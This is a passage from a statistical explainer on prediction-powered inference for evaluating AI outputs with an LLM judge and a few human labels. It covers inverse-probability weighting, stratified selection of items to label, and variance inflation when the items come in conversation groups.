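A team can favour the most suspicious outputs for labelling without biasing the estimate if it records how likely each item was to be chosen. Zou and colleagues weight each labelled item by one over that probability, so an output with a 10% chance of being labelled counts ten times. They give versions of PPI for estimating the average over all items, over only the unlabelled items, and over the kind of items that people labelled.

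If the team doesn't know the probability that each output was labelled, it can estimate these probabilities from the features of the items, but the accuracy of the result then depends on the model used to estimate them. Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being labelled.

Choosing items on purpose can even improve the estimate. In the running example, the judge accepts 78% of the pool. Suppose the team draws 31 of its 40 items at random from the accepted outputs and 9 from the rejected ones, and estimates

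θ̂ = 0.78 × (average label among accepted) + 0.22 × (average label among rejected).

Choosing the labelled sample to match the pool's shares of accepted and rejected outputs gives an unbiased estimate with a relative MSE of 0.66, exactly the value PPI++ would reach if its best weight were known. Because the sample matches the pool, there is no chance imbalance to adjust for and no weight to estimate. With a random sample of 40, the relative MSE is 0.71 for the single-sample estimator and 0.79 for the cross-fitted one. Rejected outputs are also harder to predict, so labelling a few more of them, with 27 accepted and 13 rejected, lowers the relative MSE from 0.66 to 0.62.

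The team must run the judge before it chooses what to label, which costs little because it needs the verdicts anyway.

### Items that come in groups

Many evaluations contain several items from the same source, such as four answers from one conversation. If one answer in a conversation is bad, the others are more likely to be bad too, so 40 such answers carry less information than 40 answers from different conversations. With k items per group, the variance of the plain average grows by a factor of

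1 + (k − 1)r,

where r is the correlation between two labels from the same group. With ten conversations of four answers each and r = 0.3, the factor is 1.9. The standard error in the running example rises from 6.3 points to 8.7, and the 40 labels are worth about 21 independent ones.

Sampling whole conversations of equal size also changes the relevant correlation for the judge, which is now between the average human label and the average verdict in each conversation. This can be higher or lower than the item-level correlation. Suppose the item-level correlation is 0.58, as in the running example, and the judge's verdicts are also correlated at 0.3 within a conversation. If the judge only distinguishes better from worse answers within a conversation, the correlation between conversation averages is about 0.30 and the judge reduces the variance by at most 9%. If half of the covariance between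 verdicts and labels comes from differences between conversations, the correlation is 0.76 and the reduction is up to 58%.

The weight also becomes harder to estimate because the 40 labels come from only ten independent conversations. If the correlation between conversation averages is still 0.58, the Gaussian formula gives a relative MSE of 0.81 for the single-sample estimator, compared with 0.70 for 40 independent items. For the cross-fitted estimator, the relative MSE rises from 0.73 to 1.00.

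Some of the gains were measured on grouped data. The 3,355 chatbot comparisons that Boyeau and colleagues used come from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. A random split puts comparisons on the same question in both the labelled set and the pool, so the reported precision applies to those questions and may overstate the precision for new ones.

Cross-fitting requires all answers from the same conversation to be in one fold. If two of them are in different folds, the weight from one fold is no longer independent of the averages from the other, and the estimate can be biased again.
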